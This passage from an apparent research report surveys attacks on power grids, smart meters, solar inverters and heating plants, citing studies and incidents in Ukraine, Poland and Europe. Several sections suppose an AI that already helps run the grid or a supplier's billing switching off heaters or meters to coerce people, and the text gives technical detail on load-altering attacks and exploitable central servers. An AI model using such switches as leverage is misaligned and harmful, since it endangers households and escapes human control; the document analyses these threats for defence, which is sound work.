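The two sets of results are compatible, because a crude attack needs millions of devices to do much damage to a large grid, while a well-informed one may need far fewer. But the New England model is much smaller and simpler than the one Huang and colleagues used, so it is uncertain how effective a well-informed attack would be on a grid with thousands of nodes. The knowledge such an attack requires could be a serious obstacle for a criminal with a network of hijacked heaters, but it would be less of an obstacle for an AI that already helped to run the grid.

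An attacker who keeps control of the devices could also disrupt recovery. Soltan and colleagues simulated a black start in which operators had restarted their nine-node grid as two separate islands and were about to join them. Raising demand by 10 to 20 per cent, equivalent to switching on 30,000 to 60,000 air conditioners, caused another blackout. The increase needed depended on how much extra power the generators could supply. Huang and colleagues' reply did not cover restarts. The simulation matters for coercion because coercion requires a lasting outage. But operators could reconnect only districts with few such devices, or tell people to switch theirs off at the fuse box.

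Operators can also prepare for an attack. In *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor calculated how to run the New England model's generators so that no line would overload if an attacker changed demand by up to 8 per cent. One of their two methods raised the cost of generation by at most 2 per cent, and the other by at most 6 per cent. Running generators this way would protect against the cascade of line failures seen in the Polish model, but operators would still need enough inertia and reserve to prevent a collapse in frequency.

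### Less inertia, more batteries

The grid has changed since the first of these studies. During the lockdowns of 2020, demand fell while wind and solar farms kept producing, so fewer conventional generators were running. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions*, Lakshminarayana, Ospina and Konstantinou (2022) found in test models that attackers could cause major frequency disturbances in these low-inertia conditions. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), low inertia is now a lasting feature of grids, because inverters are displacing conventional generators. The number of powerful connected devices, such as car chargers, is growing too.

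Batteries help a grid withstand sudden changes in demand. Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested this in a model of the British transmission grid published by the system operator, with about 40 GW of demand. Without batteries, a sudden increase of 1,027 MW near London brought the frequency down to 48.8 Hz, the level at which load shedding begins in Britain. That increase is about 2.6 per cent of demand, or about 514,000 appliances of 2 kW each. Reaching the same frequency took an increase of 1,541 MW with 500 MW of batteries responding to the frequency, and 1,633 MW with 600 MW of batteries.

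In the case without batteries, the frequency took almost two minutes to reach 48.8 Hz. This slow decline suggests that the modelled grid's main problem was too little reserve to cover the extra demand, not too little inertia. The model is based on a 2013 planning document and gives every conventional generator the same inertia constant of 5 seconds, so it may not represent a windy night when few of them are running. The threshold is still useful to the British government, which plans security rules for companies that control large amounts of demand, such as car-charging firms, and needs to decide how large a company must be before the rules apply.

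Most of these results rest on the assumption that the grid's protections work as designed. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) that frequency control and load shedding can depend on messages sent over a communication network. Their simulator models the grid and this network together. An attacker who could disrupt the messages as well as switch the devices would face weaker defences than those in models of the grid alone.

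### Solar inverters and the 3 GW threshold

Researchers disagree about whether losing solar power would be as dangerous, and *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) describes both positions. Some argue that grids now rely so heavily on solar power that a coordinated attack on inverters could cause large blackouts. Others argue that a grid has to manage without solar power every night, so it must have enough other generation to cope. But a sudden loss is harder to handle than sunset, which happens over hours and on a known schedule, giving operators time to start other power stations. An off command could remove the same supply in seconds, when only the reserves already running can help.

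The most detailed public estimate for Europe is *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025). SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, commissioned it from DNV, a company that assesses and certifies energy equipment, with technical input from the European Inverter Forum. In its summary, DNV says simulations suggest that a targeted takeover of 3 GW of solar capacity could have significant implications for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers control significantly more than that.

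In a note to its risk scores, DNV says it chose the 3 GW figure because the European grid has to keep that much power in reserve. A sudden loss above 3 GW would therefore exceed what operators have planned for, which is a reasonable point to start worrying but does not mean the grid would collapse. DNV estimates that a loss of 10 GW would most likely start a cascade of failures, but says more research is needed.

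DNV estimated how much inverter capacity each manufacturer could control in Europe by assuming that it could command, or send software updates to, 70 per cent of the inverters it shipped there between 2015 and 2023. It counted seven manufacturers with more than 10 GW each and 13 with more than 5 GW. DNV's shipment figures give slightly lower counts, with six above 10 GW, 12 above 5 GW and 13 above 3 GW. Huawei of China shipped the most, 114 GW, which would give it control of about 80 GW on this assumption. Sungrow, also Chinese, was second with 54 GW shipped. The largest European maker, SMA of Germany, shipped 30 GW.

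The 70 per cent assumption could be too high or too low. DNV considers it cautious for rooftop systems because it believes more than 90 per cent of them are online. But about a third of Europe's solar capacity is in large solar farms. DNV says manufacturers usually lose direct access to these once they are running, though they still provide software updates. DNV also assumed that anyone with remote access could fully control the inverter, though it notes that many brands restrict this. The figures measure capacity, so switching off 10 GW of panels on a dull day might remove only 1 or 2 GW of supply.

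DNV ran its simulations on ENTSO-E's model of the continental grid, which it describes as "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation. In 2023, two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time, removing 2.66 GW of generation, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level that triggers load shedding. At the rate the formula gives for the continental example, the frequency would fall by that 0.12 Hz in less than three seconds, so reserves evidently responded in time.

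DNV was more concerned about voltage. Inverters can raise or lower the voltage around them, and if many switched from one to the other at once, the swings might cause nearby power stations to disconnect. DNV could not say how far existing controls would counteract this. SolarPower Europe published the study on 29 April 2025, the day after excessive voltage caused the Iberian blackout. Models that simulate only frequency would not capture that kind of failure.

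Outsiders cannot check the simulations because DNV left the scenarios and detailed results out of the public version for security reasons. The sponsor also has a commercial interest. The study recommends restricting remote control from countries without security equivalent to the EU's, which could help European manufacturers against Chinese competitors. The figures may still be right, but the sponsor's interest is a reason to want an independent estimate.

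### What the models take for granted

Nearly all these studies assume that an attacker already controls the devices. Maksud and Lakshminarayana state this assumption explicitly, as do Lakshminarayana and colleagues. The results show what would happen if someone could command a million heaters, but not whether anyone could gain that control.

The number of devices is only a rough guide to how hard an attack would be. Hijacking 1.5 million appliances one home at a time would be a huge task, though perhaps not an impossible one. Soltan and colleagues cite Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that reached about 600,000 within a few months. But Mirai consisted mainly of low-power equipment such as cameras and routers, scattered around the world, and would have been little use for changing a grid's frequency. If the appliances all take commands from one manufacturer's server, reaching a million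 of them may be hardly more difficult than reaching a thousand. Soltan and colleagues calculated that smart thermostats in North America could already control 35 GW of air conditioning in 2018, if each controlled two 1 kW units, though no single company or server commanded all of them.

Researchers have only begun to combine grid models with evidence about which devices attackers can actually access. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) notes that earlier internet scans had found many vulnerable devices but had not systematically examined solar equipment or linked its exposure to effects on the grid. The paper focuses on what attackers could do with the inverters exposed today.

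Simulations also usually cover only a minute or two, until the frequency has either recovered or collapsed. They are therefore little help in estimating whether an outage would last an hour or a week, which depends on repairs, staff and whether the attacker still has access.

An AI trying to coerce people might not need to disturb the grid. If it could switch off a million heaters, it could do so gradually, so that power stations could adjust, and then keep them off. A grid model would show only a modest fall in demand, even though a million homes were getting cold. The effect of this more direct pressure depends on how many heaters, meters and other devices already have a remote off switch, and on whether the people living with them can override it.

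## Remote off switches already installed, and what tests and use have shown

Of the remote off switches already installed, those in smart electricity meters could probably cut off the most homes directly. These meters send readings to the supplier over a network, and many contain a switch that can disconnect the whole house. In 2010, when utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of them in Europe and North America, Anderson and Fuloria warned that nobody had agreed how to stop attackers from using the switch.

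### Why suppliers wanted a switch in the meter

Suppliers wanted remote switches mainly to deal with unpaid bills. In Europe they could not simply cut off a household that stopped paying, so they moved it to a prepayment meter. That could take court orders and home visits, and in some neighbourhoods staff faced threats. With a remote switch, a supplier could make the change from its office. The Italian utility Enel, which had already installed over 30 million smart meters, had saved a lot of money this way.

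The switch was also useful in university towns, where tenants change often, and it could make planned power cuts fairer. Households that shared a line with a police station or a doctor's surgery normally escaped such cuts, but a switch in every meter would let the authorities choose which homes to cut off. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that a government could use the same power to black out families that missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this but expected the possibility to make people uneasy.

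Britain's plan worried them most, because all commands would pass through one central hub. In their worst case, an attacker takes over the hub, tells tens of millions of meters to disconnect and locks the suppliers out. Electricians and householders have to wire around the meters one at a time. Millions of homes lose power for days, and some for weeks. People die of cold, of failed medical equipment, or of electric shock while trying to do the repair themselves. Replacing the meters takes years.

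Their list of possible attackers included hostile states, terrorists, environmental activists, and a criminal who switches off some of a company's meters and threatens to switch off many more unless it pays a ransom. The criminal's threat is close to the leverage argument, although the criminal wants money and pressures a company, not the households.

### Safeguards for the meter switch

An "on" button on every meter would let customers undo a remote shutdown, but customers who owed money could press it too, and suppliers would lose the debt-collection tool they wanted the switch for. As a compromise, prepayment meters commonly include a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours that the customer can release by pressing a button. A 2 kW electric heater would use that up in ten hours.

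Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a meter should warn the household and then wait, perhaps for 14 days, before obeying a command to switch to prepayment. An attack using that command would then become obvious long before anyone lost power. But they noted that commands to cut demand in an emergency might have to work without notice. They also noted that an attacker could cut off prepaying customers by raising the price so high that their credit ran out almost at once.

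Notice periods also don't restore control after someone steals a supplier's digital keys, the secret codes that prove a command is genuine. If one supplier's keys were stolen, its customers could move to another supplier, which would take over their meters. But an attacker who stole the second supplier's keys could use the same mechanism to spread the attack. The authors therefore proposed that a takeover should need the consent of two suppliers, or of one supplier and the regulator. They borrowed this idea from the control of nuclear weapons, where some actions need the consent of several people. They also proposed that the regulator's equipment should normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day.

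This limit would slow recovery as well as an attack. The supplier in their example has four million customers, and moving them all at 4,000 takeovers a day would take 1,000 days. The regulator would therefore need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, which would give an attacker a reason to fake one.

Another of their proposals would make the switch less necessary. When power is short, a supplier could raise the price from 15 pence to 150 pence a unit for two hours instead of disconnecting homes. Most people would cut back or use a battery, and anyone who badly needed power could still buy it.

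Britain built the central hub, which the Data Communications Company runs under a government licence and which now connects tens of millions of meters. The design includes versions of two of the safeguards. Both the supplier and the hub must authenticate a command to disconnect a home, and the hub can hold back commands if a supplier sends more than an agreed number. These checks make it harder for an outsider to cut off a whole country. Shared control would also matter if a supplier trusted an AI with its billing. The AI could issue valid commands without stealing any credentials, so a second organisation would have to notice that something was wrong.

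Solarserver's *BSI fordert mehr Cybersicherheit von Betreibern regenerativer Energien* (2026) mentions a coordinated hack of contractors that install smart meters for German grid operators. The EU's main cybersecurity rules, NIS2, did not cover these contractors. Hacking an installer may expose information that helps an attacker take control of its meters, though it does not necessarily give that control directly.

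### What testers have managed to switch off or break

The Aurora test of 2007 showed that an attack through a computer could do lasting physical damage to a machine as well as stop it. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used commands alone to wreck a large diesel generator, which shook, smoked and stopped within minutes. The engineers had chosen and prepared for that one machine, and suitable protection devices can block the commands they used.

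The Norwegian public transport company Ruter looked for a remote off switch in buses made by Yutong of China. According to *Kill switches*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, Ruter reported in October 2025 that the bus had a SIM card linking its battery monitoring system to a mobile network through a Romanian provider. The manufacturer could disable the bus with a software update. Ruter found "barely any integration" between this connection and the bus's other systems, and believed that removing the card would end the manufacturer's access. Experts at Eindhoven were less sure, telling Cursor that modern chips are too complex for anyone to be certain that no other switch exists.

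Ruter found only that the manufacturer could stop the buses, using a connection that exists for ordinary software repairs. Any manufacturer that can send a repair to every bus overnight can also send an update that stops them. Solar inverters can be stopped the same way, and testers have examined them much more thoroughly.

In *Die unterschätzte Blackout-Gefahr durch unsichere Solaranlagen*, the Swiss news site Watson describes a year of tests by the NTC, a non-profit cybersecurity institute. The NTC examined seven inverters and four energy management systems from eight manufacturers, including the market leaders. It found more than 50 weaknesses, rated seven of them critical, and gained full control of four of the 11 products. Most of the manufacturers responded quickly, but some repairs were unfinished when the NTC published its results in September 2026.

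The NTC considered the dependence on a few manufacturers' servers more important than the individual flaws. Four companies made about 80 per cent of the inverters that Swiss installers fitted in 2025, and one of them made over half. Around midday on sunny days, solar panels regularly cover more than half of Swiss electricity use.

Swissinfo's *Die Schweiz hat ein Blackout-Risiko wegen Solaranlagen* reports a warning that the Swiss grid could collapse if Chinese manufacturers switched off all their inverters there while they were running at full output. About 100,000 of the country's 338,000 solar systems use Chinese inverters. If these systems are of average size, they total about 2.8 GW, slightly less than the 3 GW that the continental grid keeps in reserve. The rest of Europe could therefore probably make up the missing power, but the grid could still collapse if the lines into Switzerland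 couldn't carry that power or the voltage went outside its limits.

### How many systems one weakness can reach

Jakkaru, a small German security company, has shown how attackers could exploit this dependence on central servers. Its first finding in 2026 concerned a microinverter, a small inverter for one or two solar panels, made by APsystems of China. According to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026), Jakkaru found about 100,000 vulnerable devices online and showed that an attacker could take full control of one. The same weakness would have let an attacker shut down many of them at once.

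Jakkaru used AI models, including Google's Gemini Pro, to analyse the device's software. Its managing director, Marlon Starkloff, estimated that the work would have taken about three days without AI and took an hour with it. He thought experienced hackers could have found the flaw anyway, but that AI now lets people with little expertise do serious damage. The time saving is one person's estimate for one device, and the models were weaker than those available by the end of the year.

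The repair took much longer than the analysis. Jakkaru told APsystems about the flaw in November 2025, and the company expected the repair to take about three months because it had to change its own servers. Jakkaru published its findings in March 2026, and APsystems has since fixed the flaw.

heise online's *APsystems* reports that in 2023 Hoymiles, another Chinese manufacturer, had to repair flaws in its online service that an attacker could have used to destroy inverters. In the summer of 2026, a researcher working with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found that outsiders could easily switch off large numbers of Hoymiles inverters, according to t3n's *Balkonkraftwerke manipulieren oder abschalten* (2026). These inverters serve about a fifth of Germany's 1.4 million balcony solar systems, which plug into an ordinary socket.

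Both cases involved small devices. In August 2026, Jakkaru found a way into the online service of Sungrow, one of the world's two largest inverter makers. Jendrischik (2026), in *Sungrow-Cloud*, reports that Starkloff got from ordinary customers' accounts into those of Sungrow's administrators. According to Jakkaru, this access would have let him start or stop every connected inverter and battery in Europe, or replace their software. About 470,000 systems were connected, nearly 250,000 of them in Germany.

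| Weakness | Systems within reach | Power involved | Compared with the 3 GW reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| APsystems microinverters | About 100,000 | About 80 MW, at 800 watts each | Under 3% |
| Hoymiles balcony systems in Germany | About 280,000 | About 224 MW, at 800 watts each | About 7% |
| Sungrow systems in Germany | Nearly 250,000 | 7.8 GW at full output | 2.6 times |
| Sungrow systems in Europe | About 470,000 | 17.6 GW, measured one day in late August | Nearly 6 times |

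The Sungrow systems in Germany average about 31 kW, far more than a typical household roof produces, so they must include many on farms and businesses. Counting devices can therefore be a misleading way to judge how much power a weakness affects. The Hoymiles weakness affected more systems in Germany than the Sungrow weakness did, but only about a thirty-fifth as much power.

This also affects a more recent figure. On 2 December 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Unsichere Wechselrichter* (2026) reported that 27,000 solar systems in the German state of Baden-Württemberg could have contributed to a massive blackout. At 5 kW each, a reasonable size for a house, they would supply 135 MW, less than a twentieth of the 3 GW reserve. But the same article in another newspaper, Märkische Oderzeitung's *Unsichere Wechselrichter* (2026), has a picture caption that mentions a recent demonstration by a well-meaning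 hacker, probably Starkloff's. If the 27,000 were Sungrow systems of average size, they would supply about 840 MW. That is still well within the reserve, and losing it would be dangerous mainly as part of a shutdown across Europe.

Starkloff says he could have switched the inverters off, but Sungrow disputes this. According to Clubic's *Sans mot de passe ni alerte*, the company accepts that he got past the login but says a further password protected the inverters' sensitive settings. Starkloff did not switch them off, which was responsible but leaves the disagreement unresolved. Clubic adds that even a successful shutdown would not automatically have caused a blackout.

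Sungrow fixed the flaw quickly. pv magazine's *Sungrow patches iSolarCloud vulnerability after security researchers gain access* (2026) dates the warning to 22 August and the repair to 25 August, while Jendrischik says the repair took less than a day. The flaw was on Sungrow's servers, so one repair protected all the systems at once without any action by their owners. Sungrow says it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. It did not say whether it had told its customers.

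### Claims of hidden radios

All these weaknesses involved connections that manufacturers openly provide. But in May 2025, Reuters reported that people examining Chinese equipment in the United States had found undocumented communication parts. According to Complion's *Mögliches Sicherheitsrisiko durch chinesische Komponenten in Solaranlagen* (2025), the parts included mobile phone radios and were in several inverters and storage batteries.

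Some later accounts have gone further. Cursor quotes Guus Pemen, a professor of electrical energy systems at Eindhoven, who describes the Reuters report as being about a massive number of "kill switches". But an undocumented radio is not necessarily an off switch. A manufacturer might have included it for monitoring, or bought a circuit board that already had one and left the radio out of the paperwork. To show that it was a kill switch, someone would have to find a command that stopped the inverter through that radio.

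Such a radio would matter even though manufacturers already have an open connection, because a mobile radio could still work after an owner disconnects the inverter from the home's internet router or a grid operator blocks known servers. Testing may not rule out such a radio, because a chip has billions of components and, according to Cursor, no standard test can reveal behaviour that a designer has hidden in it.

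Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has instead based its warnings on the open connections. It told a newspaper that Chinese manufacturers or their government might be able to control inverters over the internet and influence the electricity system, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar PV hardware opens door to Chinese interference in German power supply*. In October 2026 it advised owners of small power plants to run them without a connection to the manufacturer if possible, Solarserver reports. Huawei says its inverters can work offline, but experts told Swissinfo this is hardly practical.

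### When companies have used the switch

Manufacturers and utilities have already switched off equipment in people's homes for ordinary business reasons. In 2024, a Chinese manufacturer, which press reports identified as Deye, remotely disabled inverters in the United States and other countries during a dispute over sales rights. Swissinfo reported that the inverters' screens showed "Not allowed to use". The owners had no part in the dispute. Many could presumably still draw power from the grid, but a disabled inverter could leave an off-grid home with no electricity.

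This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the switch, which required no hacking, worked against the owners' wishes on equipment that people were using in several countries.

In Colorado, some Xcel Energy customers had agreed to let the utility adjust their thermostats in return for a discount. They could normally override its changes, but on a hot day in August 2022, when electricity was in short supply, Xcel blocked this option. About 22,000 customers could not turn up their air conditioning for several hours. The override was a software setting that the company could withdraw. A mechanical switch on the air conditioner would have been harder to take away, though less useful to a utility trying to prevent a blackout.

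Devices can also stop responding without anyone sending a shutdown command. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service, which rents computers to thousands of other companies, disrupted doorbell cameras, voice assistants and other household devices for much of the day. Some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds could not change the temperature or position of the mattress. The company then added a way to control the bed directly from a nearby phone.

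The harm was slight because nobody depended on the beds for heating. But the devices came from different companies and had little in common except their reliance on Amazon's computers. Buying from several manufacturers protects a country against one maker's mistake or malice, but less so if they all rent servers from the same company.

### Why grid operators want to switch solar off

Removing every remote switch would create a different danger, because grid operators need a way to reduce solar output when there is too much of it. Germany alone had more than 100 GW of solar capacity by 2025, according to *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's energy regulator. On a sunny holiday, when factories are closed, panels can produce more power than people need.

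Inverters can do part of this work without any outside command. BSW-Solar (2025), the German solar industry's association, explains that they gradually reduce their output when the grid frequency rises. EU countries had to make this compulsory by April 2019, and the association says the function has already helped to steady the grid. Because the function needs no command, an attacker cannot misuse it by taking over a communication line, but someone who could replace the inverter's software might still disable it.

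However, frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so inverters on one street cannot use it to detect that their local cable is overloaded. It also doesn't indicate whether panels should stay off while engineers restart the grid after a blackout. In both cases, the operator needs either a remote command or the owners' help.

Sri Lanka's entire grid collapsed on 17 October 2026, a sunny Saturday, leaving 22 million people without power. The country had to rely on owners to disconnect their own rooftop solar, and the energy minister asked them all to do so "until further instructions", according to Khaleej Times' *Sri Lanka suffers nationwide electricity blackout for over 2 hours* (2026). The Straits Times' *Sri Lanka rations electricity after coal plant breakdown* reports that the authorities had to repeat the request and that restoring power took around 11 hours. Down To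 Earth's *Sri Lanka’s grid collapse has a warning for South Asia’s solar ambitions* (2026) says it took just under seven.

The country's rooftop systems had a capacity of about 2,540 MW, compared with total daytime demand of 2,000 to 2,500 MW. The Straits Times reports that the panels continued to generate after the grid went down, which made recovery harder. However, most inverters of this kind stop when the grid goes dead and restart once they detect a normal supply. The problem was therefore probably that, as engineers restored each district, its panels came back on and added power that the operators could not control.

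It is less clear whether solar power caused the blackout. Officials suspected it at first, but two days later the state electricity company blamed a faulty generator at a coal plant. The energy minister suggested a fault at a different power station, and the system operator denied that any power station had broken down. The episode is therefore better evidence for controlling solar output during a restart than for the idea that solar panels caused the blackout.

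An earlier request followed a national blackout in February 2025 that had been blamed on too much solar power. That April, the utility asked solar owners to switch off until 3 pm each day during the New Year holiday, according to LatestLY's *Sri Lanka's Power Entity Appeals for Prevention of Nationwide Blackout*. On 23 October 2026, six days after the latest collapse, the authorities again told owners to disconnect.

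Sri Lanka's grid operator had no remote switch for the panels, so it needed the cooperation of a very large number of households to keep them off. This took time, but it also meant that nobody could misuse the operator's control room to switch off all the panels. Some manufacturers may still have been able to switch panels off remotely, because many modern inverters connect to their manufacturer's server by default.

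### How likely is mass sabotage?

Several experts who take these weaknesses seriously still doubt that anyone will use them on a large scale. Pemen told Cursor that the chance of large, coordinated sabotage was small, because the electricity system is robust and grid operators are reasonably aware of the dangers. He was more worried about local power cuts if someone shut down many solar farms at once.

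Jay Johnson of DERSec, an American company that sells software for detecting attacks on energy equipment, told pv magazine that manufacturers can technically shut down connected inverters wherever they were made. But he thought they were unlikely to do so outside extreme circumstances, because their business depends on reliable equipment. In a war, a government might pressure them. Raphael Reischuk, the founder of the NTC, made a similar point to Swissinfo and added that criminals could also blackmail a manufacturer.

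These doubts are mostly about motives and are most convincing when applied to manufacturers. Deye's dispute suggests that a company may disable some inverters for commercial reasons, but one that stopped hundreds of thousands of them could expect to lose its market. An intruder with the company's administrator account, or an AI trying to overcome resistance, would not have that reason for restraint. Johnson considered access to these central accounts a greater risk than attacks on individual devices, for the same reason that the Sungrow weakness mattered more than a flaw in one inverter.

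Physical limits may protect people better than motives do. Switching off solar panels would have almost no effect on a January evening, when people most need heat and light, and even at noon in June a household would notice only if the wider grid failed. The switch in an electricity meter works at any hour and in any season, so the rules on who may use it and how many homes they can disconnect at once matter more for preventing coercion than similar rules for solar panels.

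## Attacks that switched off heat, water and power, or tried to

Hackers have remotely cut off civilians' heat, water and power, mostly through utilities' control systems rather than devices in people's homes. The leverage argument depends on how much an intruder can stop at once and how quickly people can restore a service by hand, and these attacks are the most direct evidence on both.

### Blackouts and cold radiators in Ukraine

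The clearest cases come from Ukraine.

| Date | Service lost | Who lost it | For how long | How it came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Electricity in several regions | About 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours | Staff drove to substations and closed breakers by hand |
| December 2016 | Electricity in part of Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's demand | Just over an hour | Staff switched the substation back on manually |
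| January 2024 | Heating and hot water in Lviv | About 600 apartment buildings | Nearly two days | Engineers corrected the heating controllers |

American investigators supplied the 2015 figures, and Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid operator, supplied the 2016 figures. The industrial security company Dragos made the Lviv attack public in July 2024, using information from Ukraine's security service.

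According to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, the intruders entered distribution control centres in the first attack, in 2015, and a transmission substation in the second, in 2016. One control centre operates many substations, so breaking into a few centres was enough to black out several districts.

The 2015 attackers also tried to slow the repair. They ruined the software in equipment that carried commands to the substations, so control-room staff could not close the breakers remotely. Customers had their power back within hours, but the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired that more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working and workers were still operating breakers by hand.

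The 2016 attack caused an hour's blackout, but the attackers may also have intended to damage equipment. In a 2019 analysis for Dragos, Joe Slowik argued that they had tried to disable the devices that protect the substation from electrical faults, so that staff would damage the equipment when they restored power by hand. This part of the attack failed because of a mistake in the attackers' software. If Slowik is right, the attackers expected a manual recovery and planned to use it to cause damage.

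Lviv lost its heating for longer, although the attackers did not try to destroy anything. They made the controllers report false temperatures, and the system sent cool water to radiators in freezing weather. The repair took two days, perhaps partly because staff had to work out why equipment that still appeared to be running was behaving wrongly.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland hit many more sites but did not cut off anyone's supply. During a spell of snow and cold, intruders struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company on the same day. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

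The wind and solar farms lost contact with their grid operators but kept generating, so no customers lost power. CERT Polska does not say how long they stayed out of contact. The attackers had reset equipment and changed its passwords and network addresses, apparently to delay repairs. The Record reported that Dragos found the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair".

The security failures were ordinary. Anyone on the internet could reach each farm's remote login, which required only a password, with no second step such as a code sent to a phone. Many devices behind these logins still had their factory passwords. The damage to each site seems to have been at least partly automated, which helps explain how one group could hit so many sites in a day.

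Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026). The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system had never been at risk. CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk. The intruders' access might have let them interrupt generation, but the grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped.

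ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* cites an estimate that the affected sites had a capacity of about 1.2 GW, or roughly 5 per cent of Poland's output. That is two-fifths of the 3 GW that the continental grid keeps in reserve. If all 1.2 GW belonged to 30 farms, they averaged 40 MW each, and an attacker would have to stop about 75 farms of that size, all running at full output, to use up the reserve. Dragos warns that similar access to more sites at once could disrupt the power supply.

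#### The plant that heats nearly half a million customers

The larger of the two heat and power plants did not lose heat or electricity. Intruders had been in its network as early as March 2025, but CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out the December attack. On 29 December, the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's computers. It had started to run on more than 100 machines when security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it. The attackers modified the wiper and tried again the same day, without success. They also overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server by another method.

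It is uncertain whether homes would have lost heat if the wiper had worked. The Slovak security company ESET, whose product blocked the wiper, found that it targeted ordinary office-type computers and contained nothing aimed at industrial equipment. A plant can sometimes keep its burners and pumps running without its office network. But the intruders had spent months studying the plant's automation systems, and ESET does not rule out that they had other tools for attacking those systems.

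Official accounts also differ about what customers could have lost. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska describes a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 customers. The evidence better supports a loss of heat, because the rest of the grid could have replaced the plant's electricity, but no comparable network of other heat sources was connected to its pipes.

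#### The plant where the turbine stopped

The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, at about 7 am they shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use. They also set new passwords on the controllers to lock the operators out.

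Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers to their factory settings and loading backup copies of the control programs. The intruders remained in the network until about 10:10, but the plant was out of action only briefly and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. A short stop also matters less in district heating than in an electricity grid, because the pipes and buildings are already warm.

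The staff did not know they were under attack. The plant blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated further because it knew about the day's other attacks. Its investigation took more than three months, partly because the recovery had erased the controllers' records and the intruders had destroyed most of the other evidence. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one device ran old software that kept its records through a reset.

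Investigators traced the intruders to a wind farm. The farm and the plant had no dealings with each other, but both used a private mobile network that a grid operator ran to communicate with remote sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other, and a controller at the plant still had its factory password. Engineers had treated such networks as safe because they are separate from the public internet. CERT Polska found the same misconfiguration at many Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad.

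This was a less obvious kind of common-cause failure. A heating plant can check its own internet connections and still be exposed through a weak password at a wind farm it has never dealt with.

AI had a small part in the day's attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the wiper used against the manufacturing company. The code contained nonsensical comments and a shortcut that was apparently meant to make it faster but made it slower. The group's more effective work, such as the weeks spent exploring the plants' networks, shows no comparable sign of AI.

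### Who attacked Poland

Investigators agree that the attackers were linked to Russia but disagree about which Russian agency they worked for. ESET attributed the wiper with "medium" confidence to Sandworm, a group that Western governments identify with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ESET based this on similarities to Sandworm's earlier wipers and to how the group spread them. It also holds Sandworm responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. Dragos blamed a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with "moderate" confidence.

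CERT Polska reached a different conclusion by examining the hijacked servers and routers the attackers had used. These largely matched the equipment of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which has links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska also saw the resemblance to Sandworm's programs, but considered it too general to establish who was responsible.

Both findings could be true. ESET's attribution covers only the wiper, and ESET says another group may have broken in first and handed over the access, as it saw happen in Ukraine in 2025. Programs are easier to imitate than a network of hijacked machines, so CERT Polska's evidence may be somewhat stronger.

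In July 2026 the UK and the EU publicly blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, accuses the centre of sabotaging combined heat and power plants in Poland but gives no technical evidence. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. In its second report, CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone, although the intruders had come in through one of the wind farms hit that day.

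### Water plants and dams

The best-known reported attack on a waterworks, in Oldsmar, Florida, may have been an employee's mistake. In February 2021 a sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the plant, which served about 15,000 people, and raised the dose of lye, a caustic chemical, to more than 100 times the normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, so the water supply was never interrupted or contaminated. In 2023 the former city manager said that an employee had caused the incident by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The incident is therefore weak evidence about hackers, but it shows that an alert operator can catch a dangerous setting.

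In an earlier case, the US Justice Department charged Iranian hackers in 2016 over an intrusion at a small dam near New York City (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors said the intruder could see the water level and would normally have been able to move the gate. Staff had disconnected the gate for maintenance, so no one downstream was affected and no service was interrupted.

#### The American attacks of July 2026

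The largest known campaign against water utilities began in the last week of July 2026. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, attackers disabled the controls for its well and treatment plant. Workers had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Residents lost no water, because the town's tower normally holds about two days' supply.

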